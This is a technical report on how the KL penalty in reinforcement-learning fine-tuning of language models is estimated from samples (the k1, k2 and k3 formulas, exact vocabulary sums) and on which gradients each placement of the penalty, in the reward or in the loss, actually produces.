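# Does the sampled KL penalty keep fine-tuned language models near their reference?

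## What the KL penalty is for and what counts as near

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty is a term in the objective for fine-tuning language models by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model writes text, a scoring program rates it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring text more likely. The penalty lowers the score by an amount that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model, usually the one from which training started. Developers hope the model will get better at whatever earns a high score while keeping the rest of what it had learned. Training code can't compute the penalty exactly, so it estimates it from the text the model produces. Programmers can choose among several formulas for the estimate and more than one place to put it, and some combinations of formula and placement don't pull the model towards the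 reference at all.

### How reinforcement learning fine-tunes a language model

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary coming next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the response ends. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for any prompt the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy, written π.

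In each round of training, the program takes a batch of prompts, samples one or more responses to each from the policy, and obtains a numerical reward for every response. It then moves the model's parameters a small step along the gradient, the direction that raises the average reward fastest. The next round uses fresh responses from the updated model.

The reward can come from a second neural network trained on human judgments. For InstructGPT, a set of instruction-following models described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI had contractors rank four to nine responses to the same prompt, then trained a reward model to predict which response a person would prefer. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can supply the reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a study of KL penalties, gives the example of a checker that extracts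 the final answer from a response and returns 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if not.

### Why developers penalise drift

The KL penalty is older than large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took a recurrent neural network trained on melodies and trained it further with rewards based on rules of music theory. Hand-written rewards are incomplete, and training on them alone can overwrite what the network learned from real tunes. They therefore kept a frozen copy of the original network and reduced the reward by the trained network's KL divergence from that copy. They did the same with a network that generates molecules as strings.

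Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They used the penalty to keep the output varied and to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, since that model had learned from the reference's text. In their style tasks they also relied on it to keep the text coherent, because the labellers judged only style. When they rewarded positive sentiment without the penalty, the model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly". InstructGPT's developers had a similar concern about the reward model. They kept the penalty to limit overoptimisation, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls.

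Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the penalty is useful even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. If the objective is only average reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or spreads it over those that tie. The model could then lose variety, for example by answering every request for a poem with the same excellent poem.

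The objective that came out of this work is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where y is a response sampled from the policy, r(y) its reward, π_ref the reference, and β a coefficient that sets the weight of the penalty against the reward. Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook, reports that most training from human feedback still uses such a penalty as of 2026. It is less common elsewhere. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert names GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two recent Chinese models, among those whose developers train without it. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β to zero.

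### What the divergence measures

The divergence in the objective is

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log π(y) − log π_ref(y)], with y sampled from π.

The KL divergence is the average, over responses that the policy writes, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Ziegler and colleagues steered their sentiment model to a divergence of 10 nats, which means that a typical response was about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as probable under the trained model as under the reference.

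This version, averaged over the policy's own samples, is the reverse KL. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages log π_ref(y) − log π(y) over the reference's samples instead. (*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses "reverse" for KL(π_ref‖π).) The two can give very different values for the same policy. Suppose only two responses exist, the reference produces A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and training cuts B to 0.0001. The reverse KL is about 0.10 nats, and it would stay below 0.11 if B vanished entirely. The forward KL is 0.60 nats and grows without limit as B's probability approaches zero. If training instead moves almost all the probability onto B, the reverse KL is about 2.3 nats. A small reverse KL therefore rules out a policy that mostly writes what the reference seldom wrote, but it is compatible with a policy that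 no longer produces responses that made up a tenth of the reference's output.

Because the probability of a response is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum, and the divergence splits accordingly:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ Σₜ KL( π(·|y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_ref(·|y₁…yₜ₋₁) ) ].

Each term compares the two models' next-token distributions after the same opening, averaged over openings that the policy generates. An early token therefore affects the total both through its own term and by changing the openings for later terms. Because the terms add up over the response, a reported figure is easy to misread if response length is ignored. The sentiment responses were 24 tokens long, so 10 nats per response came to about 0.4 per token. At the same rate, a thousand-token math solution would come to more than 400 nats.

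A program can compute a single term of the sum by adding up 50,257 numbers, one for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary. It can't average over all possible openings, because there are about 10¹¹³ possible responses of 24 tokens, and Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million. Code therefore evaluates a formula on the sampled tokens and averages the results. Three such formulas are in common use, known as k1, k2 and k3.

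In this report, drift means the reverse KL from the original starting model, measured on fresh responses and given in nats per response unless a source reports it per token. Drift must be measured from the starting model because developers sometimes replace the reference during training.

### The policy that maximises the objective

The objective has an exact solution, which shows how much closeness it asks for. Define

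π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for log π_ref(y) and substituting into the objective gives

J(π) = −β · KL(π‖π*) + β · log Z.

The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π*. So the ideal policy is the reference with the probability of each response multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled to sum to one. Any response with zero probability under the reference still has zero probability under the ideal policy.

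If B earns a reward of 1 and A earns 0 in the two-response example, the ideal policy with β = 1 produces B 23% of the time, at a drift of 0.07 nats. With β = 0.1, it produces B 99.96% of the time, at 2.3 nats. Both policies are optimal for their objectives, yet the first is close to the reference and the second is far from it. The penalty discourages drift but sets no limit on it. Its strength also depends on the scale of the reward, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on π* as dividing β by ten.

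How far the ideal policy drifts from the reference at small β also depends on the kind of reward. When a checker gives only 0 or 1, even a tiny β moves the ideal policy no further than the reference restricted to its correct answers. If the reference is right one time in ten, that is a drift of log 10, or 2.3 nats. With a learned reward model, a small β moves the ideal policy towards the single top-scoring string, however improbable it is under the reference. If that string is gibberish, the drift can reach hundreds of nats.

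In practice, training only approaches π*. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the highest reward attainable at each level of divergence in a small sentiment task and compared their trained models with that estimate. After two million samples, the models' rewards were well below it, but longer training closed most of the gap.

### The score function, PPO and GRPO

Training needs the gradient of an average over samples whose probabilities themselves depend on the parameters. The standard device is the score function, ∇ log π(y), which is the direction in parameter space that makes response y more likely. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇ log π(y), the gradient of the average reward is

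∇E[r(y)] = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = E[r(y) ∇ log π(y)].

The algorithm samples responses, multiplies each one's score function by its reward, and averages the results. The multiplier is called the gradient coefficient. The score function's average over the policy's own samples is zero, and much of what follows depends on this.

E[∇ log π(y)] = Σ π(y) · ∇π(y)/π(y) = Σ ∇π(y)
= ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0.

Raising the probability of some responses must lower that of others, so if every response the policy samples gets the same weight, the gradient averages to zero. An algorithm can therefore subtract a constant baseline from all rewards to reduce noise without changing the average gradient. For the same reason, a penalty whose gradient coefficient is the same for every sample does not change the average gradient either, and it adds noise.

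*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, to reuse a batch of samples for several updates without taking destructively large steps. PPO tracks the ratio between a sample's probability under the current policy and under the policy that generated it, and removes any gain from pushing that ratio outside a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. The band limits each step relative to the previous policy, but many small steps can still take the model far from a fixed reference. Language-model developers who use PPO therefore add a separate KL penalty to the reward, subtracting β times the log ratio of policy to reference at each token. They treat the penalty as a plain number, so no gradient flows through it.

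*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a model for mathematical reasoning, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. PPO normally trains a second large network to predict rewards and uses the prediction as its baseline. GRPO doesn't use that network. It samples a group of responses to the same question (64 in DeepSeekMath) and measures how many standard deviations each reward is above or below the group's average. It also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the training loss, where the software differentiates it directly. The stated reason was convenience, since this keeps the penalty out of the comparison within the group. The move also changes the gradient, as the next sections show.

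### Four questions inside "does it work?"

Asking whether the KL penalty works can mean asking whether its estimate measures the divergence. The log ratio equals the divergence on average, by definition, but its value on a single sample can be far off. In the example with β = 1, a sample of A gives −0.16 and a sample of B gives +0.84, while the true divergence is 0.07.

Even when the penalty estimates the divergence well, its gradient may not reduce the divergence. Tang and Munos point out that the parameters affect the divergence in two ways, by changing which responses the policy produces and by changing the log probability of each. Code that differentiates an estimate on a fixed set of samples captures only the second effect. In one of their small experiments, the divergence grew under a penalty built this way from an unbiased estimate.

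Even with a correct gradient, the KL penalty can be too weak to keep the policy near the reference as training increases the reward. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments, they instead adjusted β during training to reach a chosen target divergence.

An accident in the same project gives a reason to doubt that a small divergence prevents the harm that people feared in the first place. A coding error flipped the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language in effect. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else, whatever the prompt. The output would probably have been gibberish without the pull towards the reference, but instead it was fluent text that the researchers called "maximally bad".

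## Estimating the divergence from samples: bias, variance and sign

Training code has to estimate KL(π‖π_ref) from only two log probabilities for each token the policy samples, one under the policy and one under the reference. The three usual formulas come from a blog post, *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020). Schulman set out to justify a shortcut in his own code and ended up with a formula he thought was better.

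Schulman describes a good estimator as one that is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true value, and has low variance, meaning that single estimates don't scatter far from that average. Averaging n independent samples divides the variance by n but does not change the bias.

### Deriving k1, k2 and k3

Let δ be the ratio π_ref(y)/π(y) for a sampled token or response y, so that δ is above 1 when the policy gives y a lower probability than the reference does. The divergence is the expected value of −log δ when y is sampled from the policy, so −log δ on a single sample, known as k1, is an unbiased estimate of it.

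The weakness of k1 is its high variance. Schulman drew ten million samples from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and estimated its divergence from a copy shifted by 0.1. The true divergence is 0.005, and the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times as large. At that ratio, it would take 40,000 samples to bring the standard error down to 10% of the true divergence. A shift of size s gives the log ratios a standard deviation of s but produces a divergence of only s²/2, so the relative error of k1 grows as the two distributions get closer.

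The shortcut in Schulman's code was k2 = ½(log δ)². Each sample gives a number that can't be negative and that grows with the gap between the two probabilities. To see why its average lands near the KL divergence, take any smooth function f with f(1) = 0 and average f(δ) over the policy's samples. When δ stays close to 1,

E[f(δ)] ≈ f′(1) · E[δ − 1] + ½ f″(1) · E[(δ − 1)²].

The first term vanishes, because

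E[δ] = Σ π(y) · π_ref(y)/π(y) = Σ π_ref(y) = 1.

The remaining quantity, f″(1), equals 1 for both −log δ, whose average is the divergence, and ½(log δ)². The two averages therefore agree to second order when the policy is near its reference, but they can differ when it is farther away.

The fact that δ − 1 averages zero also leads to k3. Adding λ(δ − 1) to k1 leaves the average unchanged for any constant λ. Where k1 is low, δ − 1 is high, so the addition can cancel some of the noise. Statisticians call such a term a control variate. The best λ depends on the two distributions in a way that is hard to calculate, so Schulman simply set it to 1:

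k3 = δ − 1 − log δ.

The logarithm never rises above its tangent line at 1, so log δ ≤ δ − 1 and k3 is never negative.

In the test with the small shift, k2 and k3 both had a standard deviation of 1.42 times the true divergence, and the bias of k2 was only 0.2%. About 200 samples of either would give the same precision as 40,000 samples of k1. With a shift of 1 and a true divergence of 0.5, their advantage over k1 nearly disappeared. The relative standard deviations were 2 for k1, 1.73 for k2 and 1.7 for k3, and k2 overestimated the divergence by 25%. Schulman concluded that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator" than k2.

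### The three formulas on two responses

Suppose there are only two possible responses, A and B. The reference produces each half the time, while the trained policy produces A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. Then δ is 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B, and the true divergence is 0.193 nats.

| Estimator | Value when the policy writes A | Value when it writes B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
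| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.555 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.124 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.195 |

No single sample gives the right answer under any of the formulas. The averages of k1 and k3 are exact, and k2 is 11% low. In Schulman's test k2 erred in the other direction. The average of a square is the variance plus the square of the average, so

E[k2] = ½ Var(log δ) + ½ KL²,

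and the result is too high or too low depending on how much the log ratio varies. For two normal distributions of equal width, the variance is exactly twice the divergence, and k2 overshoots by ½ KL². That is negligible at 0.005 nats. At the 10 nats of Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment model, k2 would read 60.

With few samples, a biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one. In the two-response example, k2 has a lower expected squared error than k3 for batches of up to 54 samples, and a lower one than k1 for batches of up to about 700. In a simulation with a small table of probabilities, Tang and Munos also found that k2 had a lower error than k1 at small sample sizes, but k2's error levelled off as the sample size grew, while k1's kept falling.

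In the same example, setting λ to 0.74 instead of Schulman's fixed value of 1 would remove all the noise, because the corrected estimate would be 0.193 for both A and B. But finding that value requires already knowing the divergence being estimated.

### Why an estimate can be negative

A k1 value is negative whenever the policy has made the sampled response less likely than the reference does. A policy that raises some probabilities must lower others, and unless it has stopped producing those other responses entirely, it will sometimes sample them. The divergence itself can't be negative, because it is the average of k3, which never is. The connection between the two estimates is

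k1 = k3 + (1 − δ).

The second part averages zero, but on a single sample it can easily outweigh the first. For nearby distributions, the second part is proportional to the distance between them, while k3 is proportional to the square of that distance. With Schulman's small shift, k1 is negative for 48% of samples, close to the half he reports, but the share is 31% for the shift of 1 and 20% in the two-response example.

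Averaging over a batch makes negative estimates less common, but only slowly. In the two-response example, the average of k1 is below zero in 18% of batches of four samples and 8% of batches of sixteen. With Schulman's small shift, the average over a hundred samples is still negative 31% of the time.

Some developers avoid k1 for this reason. *MDPO* (2025), which describes a training method for language models that generate text by gradually unmasking it, warns that subtracting k1 from the training signal may reward a model for "negative divergences". The paper reports little difference in performance between k2 and k3 and uses k2 because it is simpler to compute. The warning is not a valid objection to k1 as a measurement, because the average is correct only if the negative values are included. Replacing them with zero in the two-response example would give 0.376, almost twice the true divergence.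 Whether negative values harm training depends on the gradient they produce, which the next section covers.

Chance can't explain a large negative average that persists over many samples if the samples come from the policy and the log probabilities are the policy's own. In an experiment in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), the k1 estimate fell sharply below zero as training went on. Log probabilities can fail to match the distribution that produced the samples because diffusion language models usually supply only approximate probabilities for a response. Decoding settings that change what an ordinary language model writes can also cause a mismatch.

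### Where k3 fails

The argument for k3 depends on δ averaging exactly 1, which holds only if the policy can produce every response the reference can. Otherwise, π_ref(y) sums to less than 1 over the policy's responses, and k3 is too low on average by the missing amount. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives a simple example in which the policy is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the reference is uniform on the interval from 0 to 2. The divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. Half of the reference's probability lies outside the policy's range, so δ is 0.5 and k3 is 0.19 on every sample. Because the estimate never varies, the samples would not reveal the error.

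A language model normally gives every token some probability, however small, so the condition strictly holds. The practical problem is responses that the policy can still produce but rarely does. In the previous section's example, training cut the probability of B from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, which gives a divergence of 0.105 nats. When the policy writes A, k1 is 0.105 and k3 is 0.005. The rest of k3's average comes from B, for which k3 is 992. A batch of a thousand samples has a 90% chance of containing no B, and then k3 understates the drift by a factor of about twenty, while k1 is within 1% of the true value. k2 averages only 0.008, so more samples don't correct its error.

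The variance of the correction term shows how bad this can get. Under the policy's own samples,

Var(δ − 1) = Σ (π_ref(y) − π(y))² / π(y).

This is the chi-squared divergence of the reference from the policy. Each term has the policy's probability in the denominator, so a response that is common under the reference but very rare under the policy can dominate the sum. When the reference has infinitely many possible outcomes, the sum can be infinite, which makes the variance of k3 infinite too.

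Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) derived the other quantity needed to compare k3 with k1 in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. The covariance between k1 and δ − 1 is minus the sum of the two KL divergences, KL(π‖π_ref) and KL(π_ref‖π). k3 therefore has lower variance than k1 only when the chi-squared divergence is less than twice that sum. For nearby distributions, the chi-squared divergence is about equal to the sum, so the condition holds and λ = 1 is close to the best choice. For normal distributions of equal width, k3 has lower variance only below a KL divergence of 0.63 nats, which is not far above the divergence in the larger of Schulman's two tests. At 10 nats, the standard deviation for these distributions is 4.5 for k1 and about 22,000 for k3.

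Equal widths are also a favourable case. Training for reward tends to concentrate probability, leaving the policy narrower than its reference. Liu and colleagues show that for normal distributions k3 has infinite variance unless the policy's variance is more than half the reference's. They then estimated the divergence of a narrow distribution (mean 0.1, standard deviation 0.2) from a standard normal. The true value is 1.134. They drew 10,000 samples in each of four runs:

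| Run | Mean of k1 | Mean of k3 | Standard deviation of k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.127 | 0.814 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 1.134 | 0.682 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 1.135 | 0.660 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.126 | 0.977 | 26.7 |

The standard deviation of k1 was about 0.7 in every run. The k3 estimates are noisy, and their standard deviation doesn't reliably show how noisy. Run 3 has the smallest standard deviation and the largest error. Computing an error bar from that run in the usual way gives about 0.66 ± 0.015, which is some thirty error bars from the true value. Its standard deviation is small because the run happened to miss the rare samples that contribute much of the average. Run 4 included at least one of them, which brought the mean closer to the true value and made the standard deviation very large.

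Amini and colleagues saw the same thing in a language model. Their reference was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews, and their policy was that model trained further to write positive ones. They cut 512 reviews down to openings of two to eight tokens and sampled 4,000 continuations of each from the policy. The average divergence was 6.76 nats per response. With one continuation per opening, k1 had a standard deviation of 0.16 around that figure, while k3, computed on whole responses, had a mean of 6.28 and a standard deviation of 2.54. When they fitted λ to a thousand samples instead of setting it to 1, as k3 does, the standard deviation dropped to 0.16, no better than k1's.

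The worst cases were neutral and negative openings. The policy occasionally continued one of them with a negative review, to which the reference assigned a much higher probability than the policy did, and δ became huge. Amini and colleagues attributed the low mean to numerical trouble in computing the ratio. Missing tail samples, as in the simulation by Liu and colleagues, would also lower the mean.

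k3 can still be a reasonable choice when the estimate is computed token by token and then summed, which *A Comedy of Estimators* notes is common in training libraries. Ziegler and colleagues' 10 nats per response came to only about 0.4 per token, and at that distance k3 can be the less noisy formula. However, a single token that the reference favours and the policy has nearly eliminated can distort its estimate.

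Schulman's construction also gives an estimate of the forward KL. The average of δ log δ − (δ − 1) over the policy's samples is KL(π_ref‖π), which is 0.223 in the two-response example. In principle this would reveal that a policy has dropped part of the reference's output, but the estimate depends on the same rare samples. When the policy produces B only once in ten thousand samples, nearly all of the forward KL of 0.60 comes from B, and most batches don't contain it. Sampling from the reference avoids this problem because B then appears one time in ten. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives the three formulas for that case, which are the same ones with the ratio inverted. Again, k1 can be negative on a single token, while k3 can't.

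### Exact sums over the vocabulary

All three formulas use only the probability of the token that the policy happened to pick, although both models compute one for every entry in the vocabulary. Amini and colleagues therefore keep the sampled response but replace the log ratio at each position with the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions:

Σₜ Σᵥ π(v|y₁…yₜ₋₁) · log [ π(v|y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(v|y₁…yₜ₋₁) ],

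where v runs over the vocabulary and the openings y₁…yₜ₋₁ come from the sampled response. Statisticians call this move Rao-Blackwellisation: replacing a random quantity with its average, given some of what one knows. Here the known part is the opening.

The estimate is unbiased because the divergence over whole responses is the expected sum of the exact terms over sampled openings. It can't be negative, since each term is itself a divergence. In the two-response example, each response is one token long, so there is nothing left to sample and the estimate is always 0.193. With longer responses, some noise remains because the models differ more after some openings than after others.

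Amini and colleagues also state as a theorem that the variance is never higher than that of k1. This holds for each token's term, but it can fail for their sum. Suppose the reference opens with A or B equally often and the policy opens with A 80% of the time. After A the two models agree. After B the policy always writes one particular token, to which the reference gives a probability of one quarter. Every response is then 1.6 times as probable under the policy as under the reference, so k1 always gives log 1.6, or 0.470, which is the true divergence. Summing the exact divergence at each token gives 0.193 for responses that open with A and 1.579 for those that open with B. The average is still 0.470, but the variance is now above zero, while k1's is zero, because the log ratio of the first token no longer offsets the divergence at the second.

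Offsets that neat are unlikely in real text. On the film-review model, exact sums lowered the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 with one response per opening and from 0.05 to 0.03 with ten. This roughly halves the variance, so half as many responses give the same precision. The gain is much smaller than k3's in Schulman's test with the small shift, but exact sums achieved it at 6.76 nats, where k3 failed. Exact sums also consistently had the lowest standard deviation on individual openings. Amini and colleagues then used the same idea for the gradient in training, and the results varied less between runs.

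The exact sum requires little extra arithmetic but much more memory. To produce next-token probabilities, the model already multiplies a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers by a matrix with one column per vocabulary entry, and the exact sum adds only a few operations per entry. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) gives vocabulary sizes of 130,000 to 260,000 tokens for current models. At 150,000 tokens and four bytes per number, the full distributions for a thousand-token response take 600 megabytes for each of the two models, while the sampled formulas need eight kilobytes for both.

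### Summing over the most likely tokens

Zhang and Ba's compromise relies on the fact that a language model usually concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step. Their estimator takes the k most likely tokens under the policy (this k is a count and has nothing to do with the names k1, k2 and k3) and adds up their terms of the divergence exactly. It then draws one extra token z from the rest of the vocabulary and adds

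s · log [ π(z) / π_ref(z) ],

where s is the total probability of the tokens outside the top k. The result is unbiased for any k, and memory grows with k instead of the vocabulary. At one extreme it becomes k1, and at the other the exact sum. It gives up the guarantee about sign: if the models agree on the top tokens and z is one that the policy has made less likely, the estimate is negative.

A variant that needs less computation adds a term for the sampled token only when that token lies outside the top k. It is also unbiased, but noisier, because the sampled token seldom falls outside the top k.

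Dropping the extra term gives a biased estimate, which Zhang and Ba call the truncated KL. With k = 1 in the two-response example, the truncated sum covers only A and gives 0.376. Adding the term for B, 0.2 × (−0.916), gives the full divergence of 0.193. With a larger k, the omission may hardly matter. Zhang and Ba trained a three-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search engine, penalising the forward KL over the reference's top 32 tokens. Average accuracy was 42.3% with the extra term and 42.2% without it. In a synthetic test of gradient error, the truncated version was more accurate up to a certain number of samples, after which its bias outweighed the noise it avoided. The choice between k2 and k1 involves the same trade-off between bias and variance.

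### Rounding when the models are almost identical

The policy equals the reference at the start of training and differs from it only slightly for a while. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) examines how computer arithmetic affects the estimates in this range. The program rounds each log probability before subtracting one from the other, so a small difference can be lost. Subtracting the models' raw scores first, and their normalising constants separately, preserves more of the difference.

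The formula for k3 also loses precision when δ is near 1, because it subtracts log δ from δ − 1 and the two are almost equal. Amos shows that with a log ratio of 10⁻⁸, the usual code in 32-bit arithmetic returns exactly zero for k3 and its derivatives. Evaluating the leading terms of k3's power series in log δ avoids this. The first term is ½(log δ)², which is k2.

Exact sums over the vocabulary can also be inaccurate. Their terms have mixed signs and nearly cancel, so rounding errors can be larger than the total. Amos fixes this by adding π_ref(v) − π(v) to each term. These additions sum to zero over the vocabulary, and they turn each term into π(v) times the k3 value for that token, which can't be negative. Schulman introduced the same correction to reduce sampling noise, and here it removes the cancellation between terms in an exact sum.

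Amos tested the arithmetic but didn't measure its effect on training. In 32-bit numbers, the effect on measured drift should be negligible, because rounding error is comparable to k3 only when the log ratio is below about 0.0003, where k3 is less than a ten-millionth of a nat. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, that threshold rises to about 0.09. Many tokens can fall below it during ordinary training, so code that evaluates k3 should convert the log probabilities to 32 bits before subtracting them, and the models should produce them with enough precision to preserve the difference.

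## Penalty in the reward or in the loss: which gradient results

Training updates a model's parameters using a gradient, so an accurate estimate of the divergence helps only if it produces the right gradient. PPO-based code usually puts k1 in the reward, while GRPO puts k3 in the loss. Liu and colleagues show that both methods multiply each sample's score function by a gradient coefficient, which makes them easy to compare. The comparison is simplest when a response is a single choice and every sample comes from the current policy.

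### The two parts of the gradient

Let k(y) be any estimate of the divergence. Its average is the sum of π(y)k(y) over all responses, and the parameters can affect both factors. The product rule gives

∇E[k(y)] = E[∇k(y)] + E[k(y) ∇ log π(y)].

The first part comes from changes in the estimate for a fixed response, and the second from changes in the policy's choice of responses. An ordinary reward has only the second part, because the score of a given response doesn't depend on the policy's parameters. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives a family of training losses from this two-part identity.

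A penalty in the loss produces only the first part, because the software differentiates the loss with the sampled responses held fixed and so leaves out how the parameters affect which responses are sampled. A penalty in the reward produces only the second part, because the software treats the estimate as a constant. Each placement gives the gradient of the estimate's average only if the part it omits averages to zero.

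The two-response example shows the size of the effect. The reference produces A and B half the time each, and the policy produces them 80% and 20% of the time. Suppose the policy computes these probabilities from two raw scores, or logits, one per response. Raising A's logit slightly raises log π(A) at a rate of 0.2 and lowers log π(B) at a rate of 0.8. If the gradient coefficients are c(A) and c(B), the average gradient on A's logit is

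0.8 · 0.2 · c(A) − 0.2 · 0.8 · c(B) = 0.16 · [c(A) − c(B)].

Only the difference between the coefficients matters. Training moves against the penalty's gradient, so a positive gradient lowers A's probability back towards 0.5, while a negative one raises it further.

### k1 works in the reward and does nothing in the loss

The derivative of k1 is just the score function, since the reference does not depend on the parameters being trained. The score function averages zero, so the first part of the gradient vanishes and the second contains all of it:

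∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[−log δ · ∇ log π(y)].

Putting k1 in the reward produces exactly this. In the example, the coefficients are 0.470 for A and −0.916 for B, and the gradient on A's logit is 0.222. Tang and Munos reduce the noise by subtracting the average log ratio of the other samples in the batch from each sample's log ratio, which leaves the average gradient unchanged.

When k1 is used as a loss, its gradient contains only the part that averages zero. Every response gets a coefficient of 1, so a sample of A contributes 0.2 to the gradient on A's logit and a sample of B contributes −0.8. The model samples A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so these contributions cancel on average, and changing β changes only the amount of noise. The code still has to run the reference model to compute the loss, but the reference's probabilities drop out of the derivative.

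Tang and Munos name TRL and Open Instruct, two open-source training libraries, among the projects that may differentiate estimates in this way. The mistake is easy to miss because the loss has the right average value. A graph of the loss would correctly show the policy drifting from the reference, even though the penalty was doing nothing to stop the drift.

### k2 and k3 as losses

Differentiating k2 = ½(log δ)² in the loss gives −log δ times the score function. Putting k1 in the reward gives the same coefficient, so the two penalty gradients are identical on every sample, not just on average. k2 is a biased estimate of the KL, but this doesn't bias the gradient, because the code leaves out the term that comes from the sampling distribution's dependence on the parameters. The remaining term averages to the gradient of the reverse KL.

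For k3 = δ − 1 − log δ, the derivative of δ is −δ times the score function, so

∇k3 = (1 − δ) ∇ log π(y).

To see what this does on average, take the gradient of the forward KL. Only the policy's log probability depends on the parameters, so

∇KL(π_ref‖π) = −Σ π_ref(y) ∇ log π(y) = −E[δ ∇ log π(y)] = E[(1 − δ) ∇ log π(y)].

The last two expressions are averages over the policy's samples, and the added 1 has no effect because the score function averages to zero. Using k3 as a loss therefore gives the gradient of the forward KL, although the value of k3 is an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL. In the example, the coefficients 0.375 and −1.5 give a gradient of 0.300.

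Both divergences are zero only when the policy equals the reference, so with no reward to work against, the penalty still leads there. But Tang and Munos argue that its pull is an accident of how k3 was built. It comes entirely from the noise-reducing term δ − 1. If the code adds λ(δ − 1) to k1 instead, the average gradient of the loss becomes

λ · ∇KL(π_ref‖π).

With λ = 0 the estimate is k1 and there is no pull toward the reference. With λ = 2 the pull is twice as strong as with λ = 1, and with λ = −1 the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference. The estimate has the same average in every case. So λ, which a statistician would choose only to reduce noise, also sets the strength of the regularisation.

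In the example, the noise-free setting of λ = 0.74 also gives the correct gradient, 0.74 × 0.300 = 0.222. This is because when the estimate is the same for every response, the second part of its gradient averages to zero, so the loss captures all of the gradient. With more than two responses, generally no single λ makes the estimate the same for every response.

### Why an always-positive penalty fails in the reward

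Since k3 in the reward produces only the second part of the gradient, the average is

E[k3 ∇ log π(y)] = ∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π).

The penalty pushes the reverse KL down and the forward KL up. In the example, these effects are 0.222 and −0.300, for a total of −0.078, so training would make A more common than its current 80%.

The coefficient k1 is negative for B because the policy writes B less often than the reference does. Subtracting this negative penalty raises the reward for B, which makes B more likely again. The *MDPO* paper warns against rewarding "negative divergences", but that reward is part of what pulls the policy back toward the reference. Replacing k1's negative values with zero would reduce the gradient in the example from 0.222 to 0.075.

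k3 is 0.095 for A and 0.584 for B. It treats both as deviations and penalises B more, because B's probability has changed by a larger factor. But B has already become too rare, and penalising it makes it rarer still. k2 in the reward has the same fault. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes k3 as "one-sided" when it is used to decide which choices deserve credit.

k2 and k3 cause trouble because they rise in both directions from δ = 1, so they measure how far a probability has moved but not which way. Subtracting a baseline can't restore the direction. Positive values alone don't cause the problem, since adding 1 to k1 would make it positive for both responses and leave the average gradient unchanged.

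The effect is hard to notice early in training. In the example, k3 in the reward gives a gradient of −0.003 when the policy produces A 60% of the time, and −0.44 when it does so 99% of the time. The quantity being minimised also has no lower limit, because if the policy stops producing a response, the forward KL goes to infinity while the reverse KL stays finite. *A Comedy of Estimators* reports that training with k3 in the reward collapsed.

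The table lists all six combinations. Its last column gives the average gradient on A's logit, which should be 0.222.

| Estimate | Placement | Gradient coefficient | Average gradient | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | −log δ | Reverse KL | 0.222 |
| k1 | Loss | 1 | Zero | 0 |
| k2 | Reward | ½(log δ)² | Neither KL | −0.049 |
| k2 | Loss | −log δ | Reverse KL | 0.222 |
| k3 | Reward | δ − 1 − log δ | Reverse KL minus forward KL | −0.078 |
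| k3 | Loss | 1 − δ | Forward KL | 0.300 |

*A Comedy of Estimators* tested k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss, on a small model of binary sequences whose exact gradient is known. Across 200 trials of 1,000 samples each, only k1 in the reward gave an unbiased gradient.

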